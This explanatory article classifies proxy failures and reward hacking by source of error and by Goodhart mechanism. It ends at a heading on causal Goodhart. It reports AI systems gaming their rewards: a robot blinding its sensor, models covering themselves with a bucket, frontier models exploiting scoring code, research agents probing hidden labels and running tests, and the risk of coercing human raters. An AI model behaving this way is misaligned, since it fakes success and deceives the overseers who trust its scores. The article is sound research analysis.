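# Classifying proxy failures by source of error and by mechanism of divergence

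## What is a proxy failure, and what are the two ways of sorting such failures?

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal. A proxy failure occurs when optimizing the proxy serves the goal much less than people expected, or harms it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives everyday examples of proxies: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Neth notes that people keep using proxies because the true value is often too complicated to measure, and they still have to base decisions on something.

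The term "proxy failure" comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024). John, Caldwell and colleagues chose it by analogy with "market failure" and meant it to cover partial divergences as well as total ones. The title's dead rats refer to Hanoi, where French colonial officials in 1902 tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a bounty for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon saw tailless rats running through the city, perhaps because the catchers had let them live to breed. Some residents had also begun to farm rats.

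In machine learning, where training can push a number up very hard, proxy failure is usually called reward hacking. Researchers sort such failures in two ways. Lists from machine learning are organized by source of error, the part of the designer's setup that left a gap between proxy and goal. The Goodhart categories, named after an economist, are organized by mechanism of divergence, the way optimization turns that gap into a loss. Researchers have not settled how the two classifications relate.

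### A cleaning robot and its score

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a much-used example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designer trains it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the robot so that it collects more of a numerical reward. The designer wants a clean office and gives reward when the robot's camera sees no messes. Amodei and colleagues write that such a robot "might simply close its eyes" and never clean anything.

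The goal, G, is what the designer wants, and the proxy, M, is the quantity that training optimizes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats both as functions that assign a number to every possible state of the world. The designer cannot compute G and so acts on M alone. While the robot's eyes are open, M and G mostly rise and fall together, because mopping up a spill raises both. But in the state where its eyes are shut, M is at its maximum and the floor is as dirty as before.

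John and colleagues define optimization as any feedback that promotes an increase of the proxy, whether through incentives, reinforcement or selection. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, add that the process only has to tend towards higher scores, not reach the best possible one. Neither definition includes intent. The rat farmers of Hanoi knew what they were doing, but a robot can exploit a proxy without any wish to deceive. Closing its eyes raises the robot's score, as mopping does, so training reinforces both.

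Reward hacking is a proxy failure in which an AI system gets high reward in a way its designer did not intend. A related term is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples is a student who copies another student's homework.

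Proxies nearly always differ from goals, but the difference can be harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the designer forgets the kitchen and gives one point for each of the other two, a higher score never means a dirtier house. If the designer gives a point only for the attic, it can, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 while cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it and the goal rank at least one pair of policies (rules of behaviour) in opposite order.

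Even a hackable proxy may do no damage in a given case. Neth considers two goods, happiness x and beauty y, where the goal is to maximize x + y but the proxy counts only x. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Maximizing the proxy drives beauty to zero and gives a total of about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, though splitting the same resources evenly would have given about 6.64. The gap between proxy and goal is the same in both cases, so a full account of what happened must also describe the effect of optimizing the proxy.

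### Goodhart's law

The general observation is older than machine learning. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." McIntyre (2000) repeats an encyclopaedia's explanation that this happens in monetary policy because financial institutions can easily devise new types of financial asset. If a central bank tries to control one measure of money, business will move into assets that the measure leaves out.

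Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it this way in a 1997 article on audits in British universities, and McIntyre notes that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her version is easier to remember and applies much more widely, but it mentions only the measure, whereas Goodhart's sentence is about a regularity, a relation between two quantities that holds as long as nobody uses it for control.

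Neither wording explains the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant suspect that people now apply the law so broadly that its meaning is ambiguous. They define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Two questions about the closed eyes

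The designer's setup allowed the robot to score well in a dirty office because the reward depended on an imperfect camera. Amodei and colleagues put the case under "partially observed goals": a robot can confirm the state of the office only through its perceptions, which show part of the office at best, so a reward based on them is just as imperfect. The source of error here is an observation limit. This fits their general approach of sorting safety problems by "where in the process things went wrong".

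The mechanism of divergence is how optimization made the score stop tracking the room's cleanliness. Here, the robot changed the measurement and left the room as it was. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. Someone sets the metric M directly without changing anything else, and after that M carries no information about the goal G.

Both answers are true, and one can change while the other stays the same. Amodei and colleagues give an example in which the designer notices that a robot's success normally goes along with the amount of bleach it uses, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. This failure comes from the designer's choice of what to measure, not from the camera. Yet the robot does the same kind of thing as before, since it raises the measured number without cleaning the room.

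In the opposite variation, the designer bolts the camera to the ceiling, out of reach, tests a hundred robots and keeps the one with the fewest visible messes. The camera still has blind corners. The winner will probably be a good cleaner, but probably also a lucky one, whose leftover dirt happened to lie where the camera could not see it. Its score will therefore be too high for how clean the office is. The observation limit is the same as with the closed eyes, but here the error arises from how the designer chose the winner, since no robot manipulated anything.

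Researchers have built and tested a version of the eyes-closed robot. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues, includes a garden in which each tomato plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward for plants that look watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered to it. A separate measure, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually watered.

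Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned this garden into text and let four language models of 2025 act in it, without any training on the task. They averaged the results over 100 episodes:

| Model | Observed reward (M) | Hidden reward (G) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

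Three of the four models received observed rewards far higher than the quality of their gardens justified. The ranking by observed reward is the exact reverse of the ranking by hidden reward, so a designer who picked the model with the highest observed reward would have picked the worst gardener. Only the top model's lead in hidden reward is clear, because the other three have similar hidden rewards. All four stayed well below the attainable hidden reward of about 15.

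Some of the gap may come from models not knowing what to do rather than from cunning, because the prompts included the grid and the possible actions but did not include the task, which was to water tomatoes. Çağatan and Zhao tested this possibility in a different environment, a boat race, by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct its task. The model's hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, though Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached 48.42 without being told the task.

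The garden also shows that a failure's source can be classified in more than one defensible way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classifies the bucket as reward gaming, the exploitation of a loophole in how the designer specified the reward. Çağatan and Zhao classify the same environment as observation or reward tampering, which puts the fault in what the agent can reach. Both labels have a basis, because the reward depends on what the agent sees and the agent can reach the bucket. Skalse and colleagues call the line between gaming and tampering somewhat imprecise, and the cleaning robot is a borderline case because its eyelids are both part of its sensor and under its control.

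### What a classification is for

Sorting proxy failures is useful if they share general causes, because a treatment for one cause then helps with many failures at once, including failures nobody has seen yet. Amodei and colleagues consider the objection that each bad reward is just one designer's mistake, to be fixed by designing better next time. They reply that wrong objectives seem to arise from general causes that make it hard for anyone to choose the right objective.

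A classification can do three jobs. The first is to help find the fault. If a cleaning robot gets a perfect score but leaves the floor dirty, its designer can use a list of sources of error to check the camera, the reward formula, and the parts of the machinery that the robot can access.

Knowing the mechanism can also help to predict how the failure will grow. If the ceiling camera's errors are random, choosing more strictly among the hundred robots still yields a cleaner office on average, though less clean than you would expect from the scores. There is no such gain when a robot closes its eyes, because its score is already at its maximum and nothing in the reward favours opening them again. Amodei and colleagues expect that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward will not be inclined to stop. The source of error is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference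 in outlook.

The last step is to choose a remedy. Amodei and colleagues discuss capping the reward, which can remove the appeal of rare strategies with enormous payoffs. But they note that a cap does not stop a robot from closing its eyes, since doing so earns no more reward than a clean office would. Moving the camera to the ceiling does stop this, but blind corners remain, so a robot can still win by luck. The designer needs more cameras to cover those corners, or a person who occasionally walks through the office.

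### Three positions on how the classifications relate

The bleach and ceiling camera examples count against a strict one-to-one match between sources of error and mechanisms of divergence, in which an observation limit, for instance, would always lead to one kind of divergence and a badly chosen reward to another. They are still consistent with a looser match, in which a given source makes one mechanism much more likely than the rest. The comparison is also confusing because Amodei and colleagues include Goodhart's law in their own list of sources, alongside the partially observed goal.

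On the opposite view, the two classifications are orthogonal, meaning that a failure's value on one neither fixes nor predicts its value on the other. Failures should therefore be sorted with a crossed scheme, a table that gives each failure one value for its source and another for its mechanism. Made-up examples about robots provide only limited support for this view. They show that unexpected pairs of source and mechanism are possible, but showing that the source doesn't predict the mechanism requires data on how often each pair occurs among real failures.

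Another view is that source and mechanism are successive stages of one causal chain, in which a designer leaves a gap, optimization exploits it, and the goal suffers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this view. It attributes reward hacking to three forces. The first is objective compression, in which an evaluator reduces the many things people care about to a single score. The second is optimization amplification, in which training drives the model towards outputs where that score is wrong. The third is the co-adaptation of evaluator and model, which often settle on shared blind spots. The paper sorts remedies by which of these forces they act on. Because co-adaptation lets the optimized model affect the measure in turn, the causation it describes is partly a loop.

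The chain view does not strictly rule out either of the others, since its two stages can be tightly or loosely coupled. On this view, every proxy failure has a source followed by a mechanism, and a table that treats the two as separate labels loses that order.

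## What do machine learning lists of error sources record?

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents with machine learning systems into three groups by origin. They defined an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind and the finished system did something harmful and unexpected. First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that even perfect learning leads to harm. Second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. For instance, a cleaning robot should throw out stray candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask everyone in the office about every object. Third, the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong, as when a robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

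Amodei and colleagues classify reward hacking as a problem of having the wrong objective, but proxies also arise when the right objective takes too long to check. Nobody can inspect an office for hours after every training episode, so a designer may check only whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Amodei and colleagues warn that such quick checks make reward hacking worse. A designer can therefore know exactly what the right objective is and still end up with a hackable proxy.

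### Six ways in which reward hacking arises

Amodei and colleagues list six ways in which reward hacking can occur. The robot that closes its eyes illustrates one of them, which they call partially observed goals. Designers often have little choice but to base the reward on what the robot perceives, because no sensor reports the full state of an office. In principle, there is always a reward function, defined only on what the robot has seen and done, that is equivalent to the true objective. It would depend on the robot's whole history and not just on its current view. If the robot saw a spill, left it there and then shut its eyes, the history would still show a dirty floor, and the robot would gain nothing. But Amodei and colleagues add that these reward functions are often far too hard to use, because they involve complicated dependencies over long periods.

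Under "complicated systems", *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* compares reward hacks to software bugs. Longer programs contain more bugs, and a more complex agent with more strategies available is similarly more likely to have some way of hacking its reward. For example, an agent could in principle execute arbitrary code from within the video game Super Mario. Even if the designer of a game-playing agent picks a sensible reward, the game's program may contain an unplanned way for the agent to obtain it.

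"Abstract rewards" arise when the designer wants to reward something that no simple formula captures, such as meeting a conceptual goal, and so trains a neural network to recognize it. Amodei and colleagues point out that such networks are vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples, inputs that lead a network to a badly wrong answer. A learned reward with very many input dimensions may be hackable if it takes absurdly high values along just one of them.

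*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes a later example of this from OpenAI. The team of Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 list, accidentally optimized a language model too hard against a second model that scored text for positive sentiment. The language model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party, however the story began. Christiano explained that a weak predictor of sentiment is probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

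The "Goodhart's law" entry covers cases where a designer picks a quantity that seems to correlate with success, but strong optimization breaks the correlation. The robot that pours bleach down the drain is an example.

The example of "feedback loops" is a system for placing advertisements. The designer uses clicks to find out which advertisements are most useful, and the placement algorithm shows popular ones in larger type. Larger type attracts more clicks, which lead to still larger type. An advertisement that was briefly popular can then dominate permanently, and the click count mostly measures the algorithm's earlier decisions.

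The last entry, "environmental embedding", concerns the fact that something physical has to compute the reward. Even the score of a board game depends on a sensor or a set of transistors, although textbook reinforcement learning treats reward as coming directly from the environment. An agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with the sensor and give itself any reward, which researchers often call wireheading. Amodei and colleagues are especially concerned about setups in which a person supplies the reward, since the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They also think wireheading is a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid, because designers cannot implement an abstract objective perfectly faithfully if some sequence of actions physically replaces it.

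In 2016 much of this was a forecast. Agents already exploited glitches to win video games, but Amodei and colleagues thought that in the relatively simple systems of the day these problems might not occur, or that developers could correct them without much harm. For example, someone would notice a broken advertising loop after a temporary loss of revenue. By the mid-2020s the problem was routine. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that AI systems reached impossibly high scores on METR's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of reward hacking with tools on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant tuned with reinforcement learning. The comparison covers a single model family, so it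 is only suggestive evidence that such training encourages exploits.

### Three sources of error

The six entries overlap, and three sources of error are enough for most purposes. An observation limit means the reward depends on what sensors or graders can observe, which is only part of what matters. A reward design error means the designer chose, or a network learned, a quantity other than the one the designer cares about. Environment access means the agent can change whatever computes or carries its reward.

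| Entry in the 2016 list | Nearest source of error | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | Observation limit | Well |
| Abstract rewards | Reward design error | Well |
| Environmental embedding | Environment access | Well |
| Goodhart's law | Reward design error | The bleach example fits, the definition does not |
| Feedback loops | Reward design error or environment access | Poorly |
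| Complicated systems | None | A condition that makes every gap likelier |

"Complicated systems" has no group of its own because complexity is not a particular fault. A more complex robot has more ways to avoid seeing dirt, satisfy a badly chosen formula or reach its own sensors. A system's complexity is a good reason for its designer to look harder for the error, but it doesn't help to locate it.

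Feedback loops are hard to assign to a single source of error because the advertising example has two possible faults. The first is the choice of clicks as a measure of usefulness, which is a reward design error. The second is letting the algorithm set the type size, which affects the number of clicks it later counts. This second fault is environment access only in a loose sense, because the algorithm never alters the counter itself.

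*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the sources of loopholes more coarsely than the 2016 list, into reward gaming and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. These correspond to reward design errors and environment access. Learned rewards come under gaming, with a qualification that the 2016 entry lacks. An attacker in a laboratory can feed a network any image, but an agent has to produce the misleading observations in its own environment, so it may never reach a serious weakness in a learned reward.

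The two-way division has no separate category for observation limits, which matters to anyone trying to find a fault. A designer can choose the right rule (reward a clean office), keep the agent away from the scoring program, and still go wrong because the camera shows only half the room. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of error within reward design itself. The first is misweighting, such as giving too little weight to carbon emissions in a traffic controller. The second is ontological error, such as measuring congestion by average speed when commuting time is what counts. The third is error of scope, such as monitoring only the highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets.

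### Two entries that describe optimization

The poor fits all arise because a source of error is something a designer could in principle find by examining the setup before training begins. The designer could see that the camera has a limited view, that a neural network computes the reward, or that the score sensor is within the agent's reach. In the bleach example, too, the designer could read the reward formula and see that it counts bleach.

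The entry "Goodhart's law" differs in that it records what optimization did to the proxy. Amodei and colleagues define it as a correlation that holds until someone optimizes hard, so inspecting an untrained robot cannot reveal the breakdown. Manheim and Garrabrant define all Goodhart effects in nearly the same way. The source of error in the entry's example is a mistake in reward design, which is not reflected in the entry's name.

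Nearly every case satisfies the definition of "Goodhart's law", so that entry can't separate one case from another. The number of visible messes is a good guide to cleanliness until a robot learns to close its eyes, so that case fits both "Goodhart's law" and "partially observed goals". The board-game case also fits "Goodhart's law", because the displayed score tracks skill until the agent tampers with the sensor. Two people could therefore file the same failures under different entries while agreeing on all the facts.

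Amodei and colleagues describe feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the correlation breaks because part of the objective amplifies itself. One item on the list is therefore a subtype of another. Self-amplification also unfolds over time, so this item too describes what optimization does.

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) treats feedback loops as a factor that can compound failures of a metric, rather than as a kind of Goodhart effect, and leaves them out of his list of failure modes. His example, taken from O'Neil, is a system that predicts more crime in areas with a high concentration of minorities. The police send more officers there, the officers find more crime, and the new records go back into training, where they reinforce the original unjustified assumption. The designer's fault is checking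 the system's predictions against data that those predictions helped to produce.

The policing example suggests that a feedback loop has two parts, which the 2016 entry doesn't distinguish. The source of error is the connection in the setup that feeds the system's output back as input, which a designer can find on a diagram. The other part is the amplification that follows once the system runs.

Amodei and colleagues wanted to show that reward hacking has general causes that researchers could study, and a mixed list works well enough for that purpose. They did not present its categories as mutually exclusive. The list causes trouble only when people use it to classify failures or compare it with the Goodhart categories as though the two were separate. If "Goodhart's law" is one of the sources, then a finding that this source occurs together with Goodhart effects is true by definition.

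Machine learning papers use the word "mechanism" for different things. Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking a "mechanism" that makes it easy to produce wrong objective functions, by which they mean a cause. *EvalSafetyGap* separates four "distinct mechanisms" of reward hacking and warns against pooling them into one rate. Three of them identify a part of the setup: exploitation of a learned reward, exploitation of test cases and manipulation of the environment in which code runs. The fourth, under-investment in qualities that nobody measures, describes how effort shifts under optimization. Wang and colleagues also use the heading "mechanism class" for a table they organize by the place an exploit targets. Readers who compare these lists therefore have to check what each entry describes.

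### Rewards and environments in 2026

Dharna and colleagues also classify failures by where the fault lies, but they use only two broad categories. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent earns reward through behaviour that follows the scoring rules but goes against their purpose. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the learning environment has too few constraints, so the agent finds glitches or omissions that let it bypass the challenge. In their account, developers usually fix a flawed signal by changing what they reward, and an under-constrained environment by removing bugs or enforcing rules they had left unstated.

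Two failures from a single project illustrate the division. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a test in which AI agents fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. They rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy units can regenerate their shields, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and attack again instead of killing the units. In other experiments, agents ran out of the zone in which the researchers' software controlled them, and the game's fairly competent built-in AI took over and fought the battle. Dharna and colleagues classify the first failure as a flawed reward and the second as a flaw in the environment.

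Dharna and colleagues based the second classification on how the developers fixed the problem. The developers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. If they had instead penalized the agents for leaving the zone, Dharna and colleagues write, the case would have counted as a hack of the reward, even though the agents' behaviour and the original setup would have been the same. The repair also affected the classification of a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiding team grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever across an endless plain. The researchers enclosed the plain and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues remark that the anecdote could easily have gone in either category, and that they chose the environment because the repair changed both the environment and the reward.

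Sorting failures by repair helps developers, who mainly want to know what to change. But the category then depends on which repair a team chose, and often more than one would have worked, so two teams with the same failure could report different sources of error. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints jointly specify a task.

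Dharna and colleagues also do not apply the criterion consistently. In one experiment, people watched video of a robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flawed reward. But the developers responded by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth, and did not change the rule for giving reward. The fault was a limit on what the judges could observe, which fits neither of the two categories.

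Some failures require several conditions at once. Peter Whidden rewarded his agent for the game Pokémon Red whenever the screen looked sufficiently new, to encourage exploration. The agent stayed in the starting town, where moving water, animated flowers and wandering characters kept producing new images. Dharna and colleagues trace the failure to the combination of a reward for novelty, an environment with random animations and an agent that observed raw pixels. An agent told only that flowers were present would not have failed in this way. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The success of this change to the reward does not show that the reward was the only source of the failure.

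The category of environment flaws is also broader than environment access. Later in the hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents apply force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground. They exploited the program that determined who won without tampering with the scoring. A bug of this kind lies somewhere between environment access and a reward design error, since the designers rewarded winning but forgot to exclude a physically absurd way to win. It would have come under "complicated systems" in the 2016 list.

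### The evaluator as the single location

The line between reward and environment is even harder to draw when one AI system grades another. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that used one language model to write programming puzzles and a second to label the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of collecting puzzles for every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that described simple scripts as requiring skills such as tree traversal, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. The collection therefore appeared more varied and sophisticated than it was. The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments. Dharna and colleagues conclude that such an evaluator becomes part of the environment that a system optimizes against.

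Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, does the opposite and treats access to the environment as a matter for the evaluator. Akhbari divides systems of AI agents that propose ideas, write code and run experiments into eight components, including the agents, the tools, the permissions to use them and the evaluator. The evaluator is the proxy that the system optimizes in place of the research's true quality, which nobody can compute. The "proxy-quality gap" is the difference between the evaluator's score and the true quality on a given run.

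Akhbari illustrates the gap with four exploits from the Automated Alignment Researcher, a system in which nine AI agents searched for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels:

- Agents ran a method many times with different random seeds and shared only the best result.
- They submitted both possible labels for a hidden test example and compared the scores to find out which label was right.
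- They ran the unit tests directly, which gave them the answers without any help from the models they were supposed to train.
- They found shortcuts in the data, such as choosing the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem.

Akhbari treats all four as weaknesses of the evaluator, either in its integrity (the protections that keep its score close to true quality) or in its handling of random variation. But their sources differ. An evaluator that accepts one run out of many has an observation limit. The tests and the hidden labels were within the agents' reach, so environment access is the closest description. A test set on which guessing the most common answer scores well is a reward design error. Knowing that the evaluator failed tells a developer which component to examine, but the developer still needs a finer list to find out what is wrong with it.

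Akhbari's scheme has the advantage of not depending on the repair. A developer might stop agents from running the tests by removing the tool that runs them, which changes the agents' permissions but not the scoring code. Akhbari still counts this as strengthening the evaluator, because protections belong to the evaluator "even when enforced by constraining other coordinates". Under the repair criterion of Dharna and colleagues, the same change would suggest a flaw in the environment.

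Akhbari also treats optimization separately, which the 2016 list did not. The part of the system that searches is separate from the part that scores, so a high score can come from good search or from a weak evaluator. The more runs a system ranks, the more likely the evaluator is to overstate the winner's quality, an effect Akhbari calls the "overfitting tax". When agents pick the best of many random seeds, the source of error is that the evaluator accepts a single run, and the agents' search through the seeds turns that error into an inflated score.

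## How do the Goodhart categories say that proxy and goal come apart?

An evaluator that accepts a single lucky run does little harm until something searches for lucky runs. The Goodhart categories sort failures by how such a search affects the relation between the proxy M and the goal G. Scott Garrabrant proposed the four categories in 2017, and the following year he and David Manheim stated them more formally and divided three into subtypes.

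Manheim and Garrabrant start with a system that can be in many states and a "regulator" who wants states with a high value of the goal G but can act only on the proxy M. The regulator selects states by permitting only those in which M reaches a threshold, without changing the states themselves. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart also requires an intervention, in which someone acts on the system to change M or something connected with it. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals.

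### Regressional Goodhart

Anyone who selects cases for high M also unintentionally selects for whatever makes M differ from G. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as M = G + X, where X is a normally distributed random error. A case can have a high M because its G is high or because its error is high, and usually both are somewhat high.

Suppose that G and X are independent and that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In cases where M = 3, G and X each contribute half of the sum on average, because they play identical parts in it, so the expected G is 1.5. A designer who reads M as an estimate of G expects G to be 3, twice its average in these cases. The measurement is unbiased, since X averages 0 over all cases, but X averages 1.5 in the chosen cases because choosing for a high M favours positive errors.

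Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for the expected G among cases where M has some value m:

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

Var is variance, the square of the standard deviation, and the fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the goal. If the error's standard deviation is 2, that share is one fifth, and a proxy score of 3 gives an expected G of 0.6. If the error's standard deviation is 0.5, the share is four fifths, and the same score gives an expected G of 2.4.

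The fraction is always positive, so in this model the expected G always rises with M. Gao and colleagues found a different pattern when they optimized language models against a learned reward and used a separate "gold" model to represent the goal. The gold score rose at first and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. They concluded from the fall that either the errors had a different kind of distribution from the one assumed here or some other Goodhart effect was at work, and they thought extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible.

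Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided with any inexact metric, while Demski and Garrabrant (2019) say in *Embedded Agency* that it seems the easiest form to beat. The two statements concern different losses. A designer can avoid disappointment by using the formula and expecting 1.5 instead of 3. But the formula doesn't change how the cases rank, so the designer still picks the same case and misses better ones.

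Correcting for error improves the choice itself only when the errors have an unusual distribution. Demski and Garrabrant describe a goal with a standard deviation of 1 and a proxy that is equally likely to be exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. A reading of 9.3 then almost certainly means a goal of −0.7, and a reading of −8.5 means a goal of 1.5. A designer who knows how the errors arise will pick the option with the lower reading. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the calculations are often too hard and that the designer's assumptions about the errors may be wrong.

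### Is regressional Goodhart an example of Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that selecting on an imperfect proxy is not in itself a case of Goodhart's law. If a coach picks basketball players by height alone, seven-foot players will be better on average than players who are six feet three, but the coach will still miss the best player, because height is only part of ability. Height was an imperfect guide before the coach used it, and it is no worse a guide among tall players. The case therefore fits neither Strathern's wording, in which a measure ceases to be a good measure, nor Goodhart's, in which a regularity collapses. The objector would prefer to keep the term for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation makes inevitable.

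The objector concedes that a correlation usually weakens within a narrow range of cases, and that people may be surprised by how far even highly correlated quantities diverge at the extremes. The second concession refers to Gregory Lewis's argument in *Why the tails come apart* (2014). On a scatter plot, two correlated quantities form a roughly elliptical cloud. Its end is rounded, so the point furthest to the right is usually not the highest.

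Lewis explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and about 500 are 3 above, the ten are richer by one unit on average. But the most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in that trait, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3. The richest of the ten therefore reaches a total of about 5.5 and the richest of the 500 about 6, so the richest person overall is probably not one of the ten most intelligent.

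Even with only a hundred candidates, such as the robots under the ceiling camera, M and G need a correlation of about 0.91 for the top scorer on M to have a 50% chance of also being the best on G. For a given correlation, that chance shrinks towards the chance of picking the best candidate at random as the number of candidates grows.

The model M = G + X, again with standard deviations of 1, can be used to check both sides of the dispute:

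| Cases kept | Share of all cases | Average M | Average G | Correlation of M and G among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| M of 3 or more | 1.7% | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.31 |
| M of 6 or more | 0.001% | 6.3 | 3.15 | 0.20 |

The average goal rises with every increase in the threshold, as the objector expects, but M becomes a worse and worse guide to which of the passing cases is better. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove this more generally for normally distributed goals and errors, including errors correlated with the goal. They call the outcome "benign" because, as long as the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal increases without limit even as the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases goes to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*,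 add that this correlation falls extremely slowly when errors are normal, but that heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can turn it negative.

The objector is therefore right that a higher M is still the better choice on average, but the proxy is a worse measure than it was. Whether this counts as Goodhart's law depends on the definition. It qualifies at least partly under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because the correlation partly collapses, falling from 0.71 to 0.31. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors does not qualify if the definition requires that optimization stop helping.

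The argument from the tails also has limits, because it assumes that the other influences on the goal are independent of the proxy. *Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart* (2026) gives Arnold Schwarzenegger as a counterexample. His success in bodybuilding brought him film roles, and his fame as an actor helped him become governor. When one success makes the next more likely, or when a strong common cause drives both, extreme values can occur together far more often than in the ellipse.

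### Extremal Goodhart

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the usual relation between the proxy M and the goal G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms, model insufficiency and change of regime.

Model insufficiency means the designer's learned version of the true relation is simplified and accurate only near the cases observed so far. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contain only cases where longer answers are better. The model learns that longer answers are always better, but this stops being true at some length.

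An invented example shows how a small error in a proxy can grow. Let s be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and let its true quality be s − 0.1s². A designer who has seen only answers of up to 100 words can use the simple proxy M = s, because the squared term is at most 0.1 for those answers, which is too small to notice. Optimization then makes the answers longer. At 500 words, M is 5 and the true quality is at its peak of 2.5. At 1,000 words, M is 10 and the true quality has fallen back to 0.

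In a change of regime, the relation between proxy and goal differs between regions. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G = M + x up to some value of M and G = M + y above it. In one of their two wind examples, instruments may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for, so the usual relation between measured speed and damage fails at the top of the scale. In the other, the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere because of the air, not the instrument. Even unlimited data from near the ground may not reveal this change, whereas very careful measurements of short answers could in principle reveal the squared term in the previous example.

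Garrabrant illustrates extremal Goodhart with two correlated, normally distributed variables confined within a boundary. Suppose that M and G each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, but that M² + G² must stay below 25, which confines all points to a circle of radius 5. At M = 3, the boundary hardly matters because the expected G is about 2.4 and G can be as high as 4. At M = 4.8, the correlation alone would give an expected G of about 3.8, but the boundary limits G to 1.4. At M = 4.99, the limit is about 0.3.

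Someone who draws a moderate number of points and keeps the one with the highest M will therefore get a good G as well. If they draw an astronomical number, they will eventually pick a point near M = 5 and G = 0, so the extra searching makes the result worse. Without the boundary, the expected G would always be 0.8 times M, and more searching would always help. Thousands of ordinary points would give the designer an accurate estimate of the correlation but almost no evidence of the boundary.

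For this reason Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. They compare the difference to that between estimating values within the range of one's data and beyond it. Weak optimization may show no sign of a problem that strong optimization will cause.

### Causal Goodhart

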